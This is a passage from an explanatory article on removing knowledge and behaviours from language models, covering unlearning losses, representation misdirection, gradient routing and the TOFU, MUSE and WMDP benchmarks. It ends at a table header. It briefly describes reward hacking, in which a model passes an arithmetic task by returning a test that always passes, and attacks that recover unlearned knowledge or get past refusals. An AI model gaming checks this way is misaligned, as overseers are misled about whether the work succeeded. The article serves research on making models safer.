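# Erasing and routing: two ways to remove what a language model has learned

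## What it means to remove something a language model has learned

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns languages, facts, skills and habits by training on billions of tokens, and a developer may want to remove some of these. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the field of "machine unlearning" to European privacy law, which lets individuals demand that a company delete their personal data. The field has since expanded to copyright and safety, including the concern that a model could help someone design a novel virus. Developers also want to remove behaviors, such as cheating on the tests that score a model's work.

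There are two broad ways to remove something a language model has learned. Erasure, also called post-hoc unlearning, alters the trained model until it has lost the targeted knowledge or ability. Gradient routing works during training, steering what the model learns from chosen data into chosen parameters, which the developer can later delete.

### How a model learns, and where

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A small research model may have 64 million of them, and Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty.

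The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step is called an update, and a training run consists of a great many updates. Deleting a fact from a model is very different from deleting a row from a database, because the updates don't record which text changed which parameter, and a Spanish story and an English story adjust largely the same parameters. *Learn to be Unlearned* calls this overlap parameter entanglement and identifies it as the cause of the damage that unlearning often does to the rest of what the model has learned.

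The parameters do have an arrangement, though. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a series of blocks that all read from and write to one shared channel, the residual stream. For each token the stream holds a vector, a long list of numbers. Every block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), and each of the two adds its result to what is already there. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector after block *l* is

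$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

with *a* for the attention output and *f* for the MLP output. The attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, which carry information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP layer consists of neurons, and its output is also a sum. Leaving out constant terms, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it as

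$$f(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Neuron *i* compares the incoming vector *x* with its weights *k*. The function φ turns the match into a strength, and the neuron adds its output vector *v*, scaled by that strength. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) made the early and influential conjecture that *k* detects a pattern in the text and *v* makes the tokens that tend to follow it more likely.

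Because these are sums, deleting one neuron or head removes exactly one term and leaves the rest of its layer's output unchanged, though later layers then receive a slightly different vector. Deletion is therefore easy, but finding the right neurons to delete is hard, because nothing in ordinary training pushes Spanish into neurons of its own. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suspect that this difficulty explains why models pruned of a concept can relearn it so quickly.

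### The forget set and the retain set

The Spanish example comes from *Beyond Data Filtering*, in which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, some in English and some translated into Spanish by another language model. They wanted the model to keep its English and lose its Spanish. The Spanish stories are the forget set, the data that carry whatever the developer wants to remove. The English stories are the retain set, the data on which the model should keep performing well.

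A good removal raises the loss on the forget set (the forget loss) and leaves the loss on the retain set (the retain loss) unchanged. Both must be checked, because a model with random parameters also has a high forget loss. Even a high forget loss with a low retain loss can be misleading. If a model gives all Spanish tokens tiny probabilities, its forget loss rises sharply, although it may still be quite good at telling which Spanish word fits best. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting an adjustment to each token's score after training, before reporting the losses.

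The examples that somebody has managed to label can differ a good deal from the ideal forget set, which is everything that carries the unwanted content. Stories in two languages are easy to sort, but real requests seldom are. Someone who asks a company to stop its model reproducing a song does not know which documents, quotations and near-copies taught the model the song. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found that natural ways of searching for them, by shared words or exact strings, often gave forget sets that led to only weak forgetting. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point with Spiderman. A developer could drop every copyrighted picture of him and still leave in people wearing the costume at Halloween, or could drop spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue and lose far more than anyone wanted.

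### Refusal, suppression and absence

Suppose a developer modifies the bilingual model, then gives it the opening of a Spanish story and gets no Spanish back. The model could be in any of three quite different conditions.

A model that doesn't respond in Spanish may be refusing to. Developers routinely train models to decline harmful requests and add classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that these layers leave the stored knowledge in place, so an attacker who gets past them can still reach it. Likewise, a model that refuses to use Spanish still knows the language, and a cleverly worded prompt may be enough to get it to respond in Spanish.

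The model's Spanish may instead be suppressed. The model then fails at Spanish however you prompt it, and its forget loss is high, but most of what produced the Spanish is still there. With a little more training on Spanish text, the model recovers the language much faster than a model new to Spanish could learn it. A relearning test measures how quickly this happens.

The remaining possibility is that the model resembles one that never saw any Spanish. Cloud and colleagues define robust unlearning in this sense. The model lacks the internal mechanisms for the task, whereas a suppressed model only performs it badly.

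Asking a model questions is not enough to tell whether a fact has been suppressed or is absent. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. Kaleem taught two small models, with 124 million and 596 million parameters, the birth cities of invented people. He then trained them to stop giving some of the answers, but froze their lower layers to guarantee that the facts were still encoded there. For comparison, he retrained models without any data about those people. He scored each person whose city had been suppressed under both kinds of model and computed how often a score from one kind would exceed a score from the other, which is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. For accuracy, including on reworded questions, the result was between 0.51 and 0.58. The models are tiny and each fact is a single token, but the true state of each model was known in advance, which is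 rare in this literature.

Researchers use these words differently. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" for any attempt to keep content out of a model's outputs, including a filter outside the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or to suppress its effects. From here on, suppression means that the model itself, regardless of its developer's intent, no longer shows the knowledge or behaviour but still holds most of what produces it.

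### Why the reference is a model that never saw the data

Removal should raise the forget loss to the level of a model that was never taught the fact, and no higher. In Kaleem's smaller model, versions that had never learned about a person gave that person's true city an average log-probability of −9.0, or roughly one chance in 8,000. The versions with suppressed facts averaged −28 and −46, and −28 is already less than one chance in a trillion. Part of that drop was general damage, because the log-probability also fell for people no version had been taught about, but it fell further for the forgotten people. If a model was never taught where someone was born, there is no reason for it to rank the right city far below the others, so such a low probability is itself a trace of the fact.

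The idea of unlearning is older than language models. Early work sought what *MUSE* (2024) calls exact unlearning, where the altered model is identical to one retrained without the data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) cites SISA, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one shard's model. SISA has to be in place from the start, and for models with billions of parameters, even partial retraining takes too much compute to be practical.

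Data filtering, which means training without the examples identified as belonging to the forget set, produces the reference directly. If the labels are perfect, no forget example affects the parameters. In the bilingual experiment, the researchers knew the true language of every story, so they could filter perfectly. They also mislabelled some of the Spanish on purpose to test the effect of errors. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came nearest to perfect filtering on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text on dual-use biology (biology that could serve medicine or a weapon). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they tested. But the labels were far from perfect. The stricter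 of the two filters dropped every document containing two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and a classifier that checked the flagged documents from the final training phase cleared nearly half of them. Real filters remove some harmless text and miss some of the forget set, so a comparison with data filtering means little unless we know how accurate the labels were.

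The match to the reference also need not be exact, because two models trained on the same filtered data from different random starting points will differ a little. Kaleem therefore trained three never-taught versions and used the differences among them as his noise level.

The reference, a model that never saw the data, also doesn't guarantee what a model can or cannot do. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may produce a phone number that no longer occurs anywhere in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Meeting the standard means removing the data's influence, and some of what people hope to get from unlearning goes beyond that.

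### Knowledge, capability and tendency

O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models multiple-choice questions drawn from 1,000 biology abstracts. The models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They had lost the knowledge (the facts) but kept the capability to read a technical passage and draw an answer from it. That difference matters more than any forget loss to a developer worried about a model with a search tool, because the model could look up the missing facts and use them.

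A behavioural tendency is what a model tends to do when it could do several things. Filtering training data seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. When other groups filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. To reconcile the conflicting results on filtering, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that it works for precise knowledge that comes from few documents, while a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without any particular facts.

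Reward hacking, the tendency that matters most in what follows, arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns code containing its solution and more code to test it. Any solution that passes the returned test earns full reward, so the model can cheat by returning a test that always passes. This cheat relies on ordinary knowledge of Python and testing, which nobody wants to remove because the honest solution needs it too. Conversely, removing a model's knowledge of virology does not change its willingness to help with a dangerous request when the user supplies the facts.

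The forget set is also different for a tendency to cheat, because it consists of the model's own attempts that contain the cheat. An automatic monitor usually has to identify these attempts during training, and it misses some of them. Success is measured by how often the model cheats when cheating is possible.

### When each method starts, and what "gradient ablation" can mean

Erasure can begin as soon as someone notices a problem. It needs the finished model, examples of what should be removed and examples of what should stay. Gradient routing must begin before the model learns the material, so the developer has to foresee what will need removing. For Spanish or virology, that normally means starting with pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. A habit that arises only in later training can be routed later. Ward and colleagues froze an existing model and routed reward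 hacking into an adapter, a small set of added parameters.

People who discuss these methods sometimes speak of "gradient ablation", which could refer to several operations with quite different effects. If a parameter has the value 0.80, the slope of the loss with respect to it is +0.5 on a batch of Spanish text, and the learning rate is 0.1, ordinary training lowers the parameter to 0.75, which makes the model slightly better at Spanish.

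Reversing the gradient raises it to 0.85 and makes the model worse. The name for this is gradient ascent, and it is a form of erasure. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which ascent on the forget set runs together with ordinary descent on the retain set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_r \nabla L_{\text{retain}} + \eta_f \nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

The two learning rates set how hard the procedure protects English and how hard it attacks Spanish.

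Masking the gradient replaces the slope with zero, so the parameter stays at 0.80. In Shilov and colleagues' version, the model processes the Spanish text with all its parameters, and every slope is computed as usual. The masking then cancels the updates throughout the transformer blocks, except in the few neurons and heads set aside for Spanish, which are called the forget parameters. (In the bilingual experiment, Spanish text also updates the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token where it enters the model, because Spanish has many tokens that the English stories lack.) From here on, "gradient masking" means this version, and "gradient routing" means the whole method built on it.

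Deleting a parameter means setting it to 0, which involves no gradient. Researchers who study the insides of models call this ablation and mostly use it for diagnosis. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, describe disabling a component to measure how much a task depends on it. Here, ablation means permanent deletion after training. Gradient routing needs both masking and ablation, because masking alone leaves a model that can still write Spanish, and ablation without earlier masking deletes neurons that each store a little of many things the model learned.

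## Erasing by training against the forget set

A developer can erase part of what a finished model learned by training it further on the forget set, with the loss changed so that each update makes its predictions there worse. This takes very little data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed Korean almost completely in a model that had learned from equal amounts of English and Korean, using labels for less than 0.01% of its training text. The choice of loss determines how strongly each update worsens the predictions and whether this effect ever stops.

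Researchers usually compare these losses on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the de facto testbed for language models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. Researchers therefore need only fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining authors to get a reference model that never saw the forget set.

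TOFU's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the altered model resembles that reference. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. A statistical test checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and researchers treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A high value means only that the test detected no difference, and the 1% task has just 40 questions, so the test is likely to miss all but large differences there.

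### Gradient ascent

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the whole correct answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary update, minimises the logarithm of *p*, averaged over the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log p$$

One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. The answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. An update on this pair shifts the parameters slightly to make the name less likely. As *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains, the hope is that raising the loss will roughly undo the training that taught the model the name.

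This loss has no minimum, because log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, so training never reaches a point where it is finished. The updates also stay large. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and for a one-token answer the slope of log *p* with respect to the correct token's score is 1 − *p*. That slope is 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.99 when *p* is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as *p* approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore makes its largest updates on facts the model can no longer produce. These unnecessary updates damage the rest of the model, because it uses the same parameters for grammar and every other fact.

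Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget 1% of the TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. The model's general performance dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the gradients of several losses on TOFU and found that gradient ascent acts more strongly on the targeted data than the gentler alternative described below, so it doesn't fail because its effect on that data is too weak.

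### Adding a retain term

The usual combination of ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set is called gradient difference, often shortened to GradDiff. As a single loss, it is

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where λ is the retain weight. A common variant replaces the retain loss with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the retain set, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

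The retain term repairs damage only where the retain set has examples, while the ascent term keeps causing damage everywhere. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give an example from a model trained this way on the 5% task. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model correctly answered that the tower is in Paris, then repeated the word "work" over and over. A metric that only checks whether the answer contains the right words would score this as fully correct. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) attributes gradient difference's large drop in general performance on TOFU to the ascent term, and largely avoids the drop by replacing that term with a different forget loss.

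### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed a forget loss that weakens as an answer becomes less likely. They started from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Their negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as rejected answers and drops the preferred ones. If *q* is the probability that the original model gave to the answer, the loss is

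$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = w\,\nabla \log p, \qquad w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + q^{\beta}}$$

Gradient ascent weights every forget example by 1, however low a probability the model already assigns it. NPO's weight starts at 1, when *p* equals *q*, and falls towards zero as *p* falls towards zero. The constant β sets how quickly the weight falls, and *MUSE* used β = 0.1. The table applies both methods to the parameter from the previous section, with a value of 0.80, a loss slope of +0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. For simplicity, the slope is the same in every row.

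| *p*/*q* | Weight, gradient ascent | Weight, NPO | Parameter after ascent | Parameter after NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.850 | 0.839 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 | 0.850 | 0.809 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 | 0.850 | 0.801 |

*p* is the probability of the whole answer, so a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ is less extreme than it looks. For a twenty-token answer, it means that each token is, on average, about a third as likely as before.

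Suppose a batch contains two forget examples, one still intact and one whose ratio has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰. Gradient ascent weights them equally, so much of the update goes into a fact the model is already very unlikely to produce. Under NPO, the intact example gets about 85% of the total weight. NPO's loss also cannot fall below zero. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO's gradient approaches that of gradient ascent.

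A model trained with NPO and a retain term tends to give fluent but wrong answers. In one of Yuan and colleagues' samples, such a model gave the Kuwaiti author's name as Fatima Al-Sabah.

### SimNPO

NPO's weights do little to slow training at the start, because every *p* equals its *q* and every weight is therefore 1. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most weights were still close to 1 during the first pass through the forget set, when NPO did much of its damage to general performance.

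They also object to using the original model as the baseline. If the original model barely knew an answer, *q* is already low, yet NPO still pushes *p* well below it, wasting effort that should go towards erasing firmly memorised answers. The same applies to long answers, which the model tends to know less well. On the 5% task, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

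Their simplified version, SimNPO, removes *q* and divides by the answer's length *n* in tokens. In its usual setting the loss and weight are

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + p^{\beta/n}\right), \qquad w = \frac{2p^{\beta/n}}{1 + p^{\beta/n}}\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

*p*^(1/*n*) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the weight depends on how well the model predicts the answer now, regardless of what it predicted originally. With β = 1, for example, the weight is 0.95/*n* when that mean is 0.9 and 0.02/*n* when it is 0.01.

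Fan and colleagues add a retain term to SimNPO, whereas *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without one. Comparing published SimNPO results therefore requires checking whether each includes a retain term.

### Maximum-entropy unlearning

All the forget losses so far make one answer less likely and leave open where its probability goes. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that it may simply move to a close synonym. Maximum-entropy unlearning (MaxEnt) specifies the whole prediction instead. On forget text, every token in the vocabulary should be equally likely. Yuan and colleagues' version of the loss is

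$$L_{\text{ME}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log K - H(P_t)\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *P*ₜ the model's prediction at position *t*, *U* the uniform distribution and *K* the size of the vocabulary. *H* is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability and is highest when the distribution is uniform. An update lowers the scores of likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones. When the prediction is uniform, the loss reaches zero and stops changing the model, so MaxEnt has a definite end point that gradient ascent lacks. At that point, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token has a prediction loss of about 10.4. In practice the developer adds a retain term here too.

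However, a model that was never taught the forget set would still assign high probability to a comma or "the" where the grammar calls for it, and it may guess at the facts, so its predictions wouldn't be uniform. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers of a TOFU model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors, and it classed 74% of them as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. They argue against imitating such a model because a false biography can harm the person who asked to be forgotten. But a developer who wants to leave no sign that the data were ever there should imitate it, since uniform predictions after one person's name would reveal that the person's data had been removed.

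*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) instead lowers the entropy on forget questions, because repeated sampling may still reveal the data even when the model's most likely answer doesn't. Concentrating the probability on a harmless answer makes this less likely, as does spreading it over the whole vocabulary. Whichever loss a developer uses, checking only the most likely answer isn't enough.

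*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* says that flattening predictions over the full vocabulary takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and it flattens only the most likely tokens. Yuan and colleagues, however, ran the full version on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning also quickly undoes MaxEnt's suppression, and a later section compares MaxEnt with the alternatives on this point.

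### Results on TOFU and MUSE

When Maini and colleagues released TOFU, they found that none of the baselines they tested was effective. The benchmark is small, at about 150,000 tokens of questions and answers. *MUSE* uses longer texts, with 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles in one test and the Harry Potter books in the other. It scores how well the model continues passages from the forget set word for word, answers questions about the forget set, and answers questions about the retain set. All three scores measure word overlap with the true text on a scale from 0 to 100.

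Fan and colleagues tested the main losses on both benchmarks with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The table shows their results for the 5% TOFU task and for MUSE's news articles. The overlap scores for TOFU's retained authors run from 0 to 1.

| Model | TOFU: forget quality | TOFU: overlap, retained authors | MUSE: forgotten passages | MUSE: questions, forget set | MUSE: questions, retain set |
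|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0.00 | 0.98 | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Never saw forget set | 1.00 | 0.97 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.42 | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.79 | 0.47 | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO with retain term | 0.99 | 0.54 | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

SimNPO nearly matches the reference on TOFU's forget quality, but its overlap score on the authors it was supposed to keep falls from 0.98 to 0.54. TOFU's summary score for general performance falls only from 0.62 to 0.58, because it also averages in questions about real authors and world facts, which SimNPO hardly affected.

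The failure was different on the news articles. NPO removed the wording it trained against but left most of the content. Afterward, the model could barely continue the forgotten articles, doing far worse than a model that had never seen them, but it still answered questions about them almost as well as before.

MUSE also tests whether an outsider could tell from the model's predictions that it once trained on the forget set. A score of zero is ideal. A positive score means that the forgotten articles have become suspiciously unlikely, and a negative score means that the model still predicts them like text it trained on. Gradient ascent scored 5.2 on the news articles, the best of the eight methods, but the model could no longer answer anything, and the score was presumably good because every text had become unlikely. Adding a retain term moved the score far from zero, to 108.1 with an ordinary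 retain loss and to −96.1 with the KL penalty, which was barely better than the untouched model's −99.8.

In both benchmarks, the researchers put the material into the model with a short fine-tuning run just before removing it. Knowledge from pretraining may behave differently. Yuan and colleagues tested this by removing information about 20 real people that Llama 3 8B had already learned well. On people outside the forget set, the original model scored 0.61. After removal, MaxEnt with a retain term scored 0.49, gradient difference 0.24 and NPO with a retain term 0.21. MaxEnt also scored highest on forgetting. These results clearly favor MaxEnt, but Yuan and colleagues are proponents of the method and designed some of the measures.

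### Choosing the data, the learning rate, the retain weight and the stopping point

The format of the forget data matters as well as its subject. In the Llama 3 experiment, the forget set consisted of short questions and answers. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz in a similar format, the original model scored 0.51, but it scored zero after NPO and 0.07 after gradient difference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scores fell far less. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the removal spread to anything resembling the forget set's format. The MUSE news result suggests that removal can also be too narrow, since a forget set made up only of original passages may leave the model able to answer questions about the facts. Including several formats in both the forget and retain sets is a sensible response, although neither experiment tested it.

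The retain set should contain close neighbours of the forgotten material, because the model is most likely to lose those too. One alternative to the losses above trains the model to answer forget questions with "I don't know". In the Llama 3 experiment, this reduced performance on the neighbouring people to zero, even with an ordinary retain term. The retain set should also include unrelated text. When Yuan and colleagues used a refinement of the "I don't know" method to remove TOFU authors in successive batches, the retain set shrank each time and general knowledge eventually declined. Adding examples from an unrelated dataset to the retain set largely prevented this decline.

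The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and those in MUSE used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for up to ten passes through the forget set. Gradient ascent is sensitive to the learning rate. In the logistic-classifier proof, the damage grows with the learning rate times the number of updates, so doubling the rate halves the number of updates before collapse.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the retain weight from 0 to 2 for NPO on the 10% task, both forgetting and general performance improved. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it, leaving well-formed wrong answers like those the reference model gives. Between 2 and 5, general performance continued to improve but forgetting got worse. Larger removals needed higher weights, with 5 used for half of the authors and 12 for 90%.

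Choosing when to stop is hardest with gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues found that its best stopping point varied from case to case with no discernible pattern, whereas NPO's forget quality levelled off and stayed there. The MUSE researchers stopped after the first full pass that left performance on the retain set below the reference model's. By then, gradient ascent had reduced that performance to zero. If they applied the rule as stated, the news model's score fell from about 55 to zero within a single pass, so a developer using gradient ascent needs to check the model every few updates.

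Removal requests also keep arriving, and in the MUSE tests general performance fell further with each of four successive requests. NPO is particularly vulnerable because *q* normally comes from the model as it stood before the latest request, so each new request resets the weights to 1. Removing TOFU authors 1% at a time this way reduced NPO's general performance to zero within a few rounds. Taking *q* from the original model every time stabilised it, but this requires the developer to store a model that still contains everything people asked to have deleted.

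### Why the loss doesn't determine where the information goes

Each of these losses is a function of the model's predictions. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as bringing the model's output distribution close to that of a retrained model, and their survey includes methods that change only the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. Gradient descent on such a loss changes whichever parameters affect the predictions most, but the loss does not require the stored fact to disappear.

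For example, suppose a neuron in an early layer adds a vector to the residual stream that makes "Basil" more likely. Training could shrink that vector, or it could adjust a later neuron to add the opposite vector, which would cancel the first because the stream is a sum. The prediction would be the same in both cases, but in the second the early neuron would still hold the name, and a small change to the later neuron would bring it back into the prediction.

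Lee and colleagues tested whether a model has lost a capability once its outputs match those of a model that never had it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and a second one, the reference, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions on both languages until the two almost matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. A third model, which started from random parameters and was trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. Copying the predictions therefore didn't cause the bilingual model's faster learning, which must have come from what was left in its original parameters.

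Training can bypass stored knowledge especially easily in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. (This router is unrelated to gradient routing.) Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, found that unlearning losses have larger gradients for the router than for the experts. Training therefore tends to redirect the text to other experts and leave the knowledge in the original ones. The overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning, where 1 means no change, fell as low as 0.21 even for text the model was supposed to keep. An attacker with access to the parameters can force the text back to the original experts. This attack had a recovery rate of 11% after ordinary unlearning, and 3% when Zhu and colleagues restricted changes to the router so that more of the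 training fell on the experts.

Restricting which parameters unlearning changes can also protect the rest of the model. *Learn to be Unlearned* trains a model so that each cluster of related texts mainly updates its own block of parameters, and later uses an existing unlearning loss to update only the block that holds the unwanted text. On TOFU and MUSE, this preserved more general performance than the usual methods, with about the same degree of forgetting.

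## Erasing by changing representations or weights

The losses in the previous section specify what the model should predict, and training determines which parameters change. Other erasure methods specify a change inside the model. A developer can scramble the activations (the vectors the model computes for each token as it processes a text), edit one concept out of them, train only a small adapter in chosen layers, or delete neurons.

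### The WMDP questions

Researchers mostly test these methods on hazardous knowledge rather than on invented authors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

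The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. They don't cover how to build a weapon, because publishing such questions would help attackers. To test whether the public questions were a good substitute for more dangerous ones, Li and colleagues compared them with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after erasure.

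A model that guessed on every biology question would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. A score of 31%, which papers tend to describe as near random, is therefore clearly above chance, though some of the excess may come from options that a model can rule out without hazardous knowledge. WMDP also doesn't test whether a model could guide someone through a long project, and Li and colleagues warn that relying on it alone may create a false sense of safety.

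Every WMDP score below comes from a model released in 2023 or 2024. The scores are useful for comparing erasure methods on the same model, but they don't show what current models know. In early 2024, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP's biology questions. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) reports 82.7% for Qwen2.5-32B and 82.4% for Llama 3 70B, both of which anyone can download.

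### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues released the questions together with an erasure method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains the model until its activations on forget text are of little use to the layers that follow. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks a layer ℓ and draws a random vector *u* of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. For a text of *T* tokens, the two terms of the loss are

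$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t - h_t^{0}\rVert^2$$

and training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. Here $h_t$ is the activation at layer ℓ for token *t* in the model being trained, and $h_t^{0}$ is the frozen copy's activation for the same token. The constant *c* sets the length of the target vector, and α is the retain weight.

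The forget term pulls the activation of every forget token towards the same target, so the activation depends less and less on what the text is about as training succeeds. The term is at its minimum when the activation reaches the target, so RMU, like MaxEnt, has an end point. The retain term starts at exactly zero because the two models are still identical, and it has an effect only once the forget updates change the activations on ordinary text.

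RMU computes the loss only at layer ℓ and updates only the MLP layers of blocks ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set ℓ to 7, so they updated blocks 5, 6 and 7. They tried between 150 and 500 updates. The forget set for biology consisted of the research papers used to write the WMDP questions, and the model never trained on the questions themselves.

All later layers keep their original weights but receive an input unlike any they received in training. It is nearly the same vector for every forget token, and it can be very long. The method appears to work mostly because of this length. An earlier version pushed the activations in a direction associated with novices, but Li and colleagues found that a random direction worked equally well as long as the vector was equally long. One likely reason is that transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer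 processes it. If an activation consists of a shared vector of length 300 and a token-specific part of length 10, the token-specific part makes up only about a thirtieth of the next layer's input.

The right length differs between models. Li and colleagues set the length, *c*, to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the larger Yi-34B. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, a variant that sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. It also tests a variant that adds random noise to the original activation instead of replacing it. Researchers still compare new methods with RMU and Adaptive RMU, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) does.

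The table gives Li and colleagues' results in per cent. The last four columns come from MMLU, the broad exam that should be unaffected.

| Model | WMDP biology | College biology | Virology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
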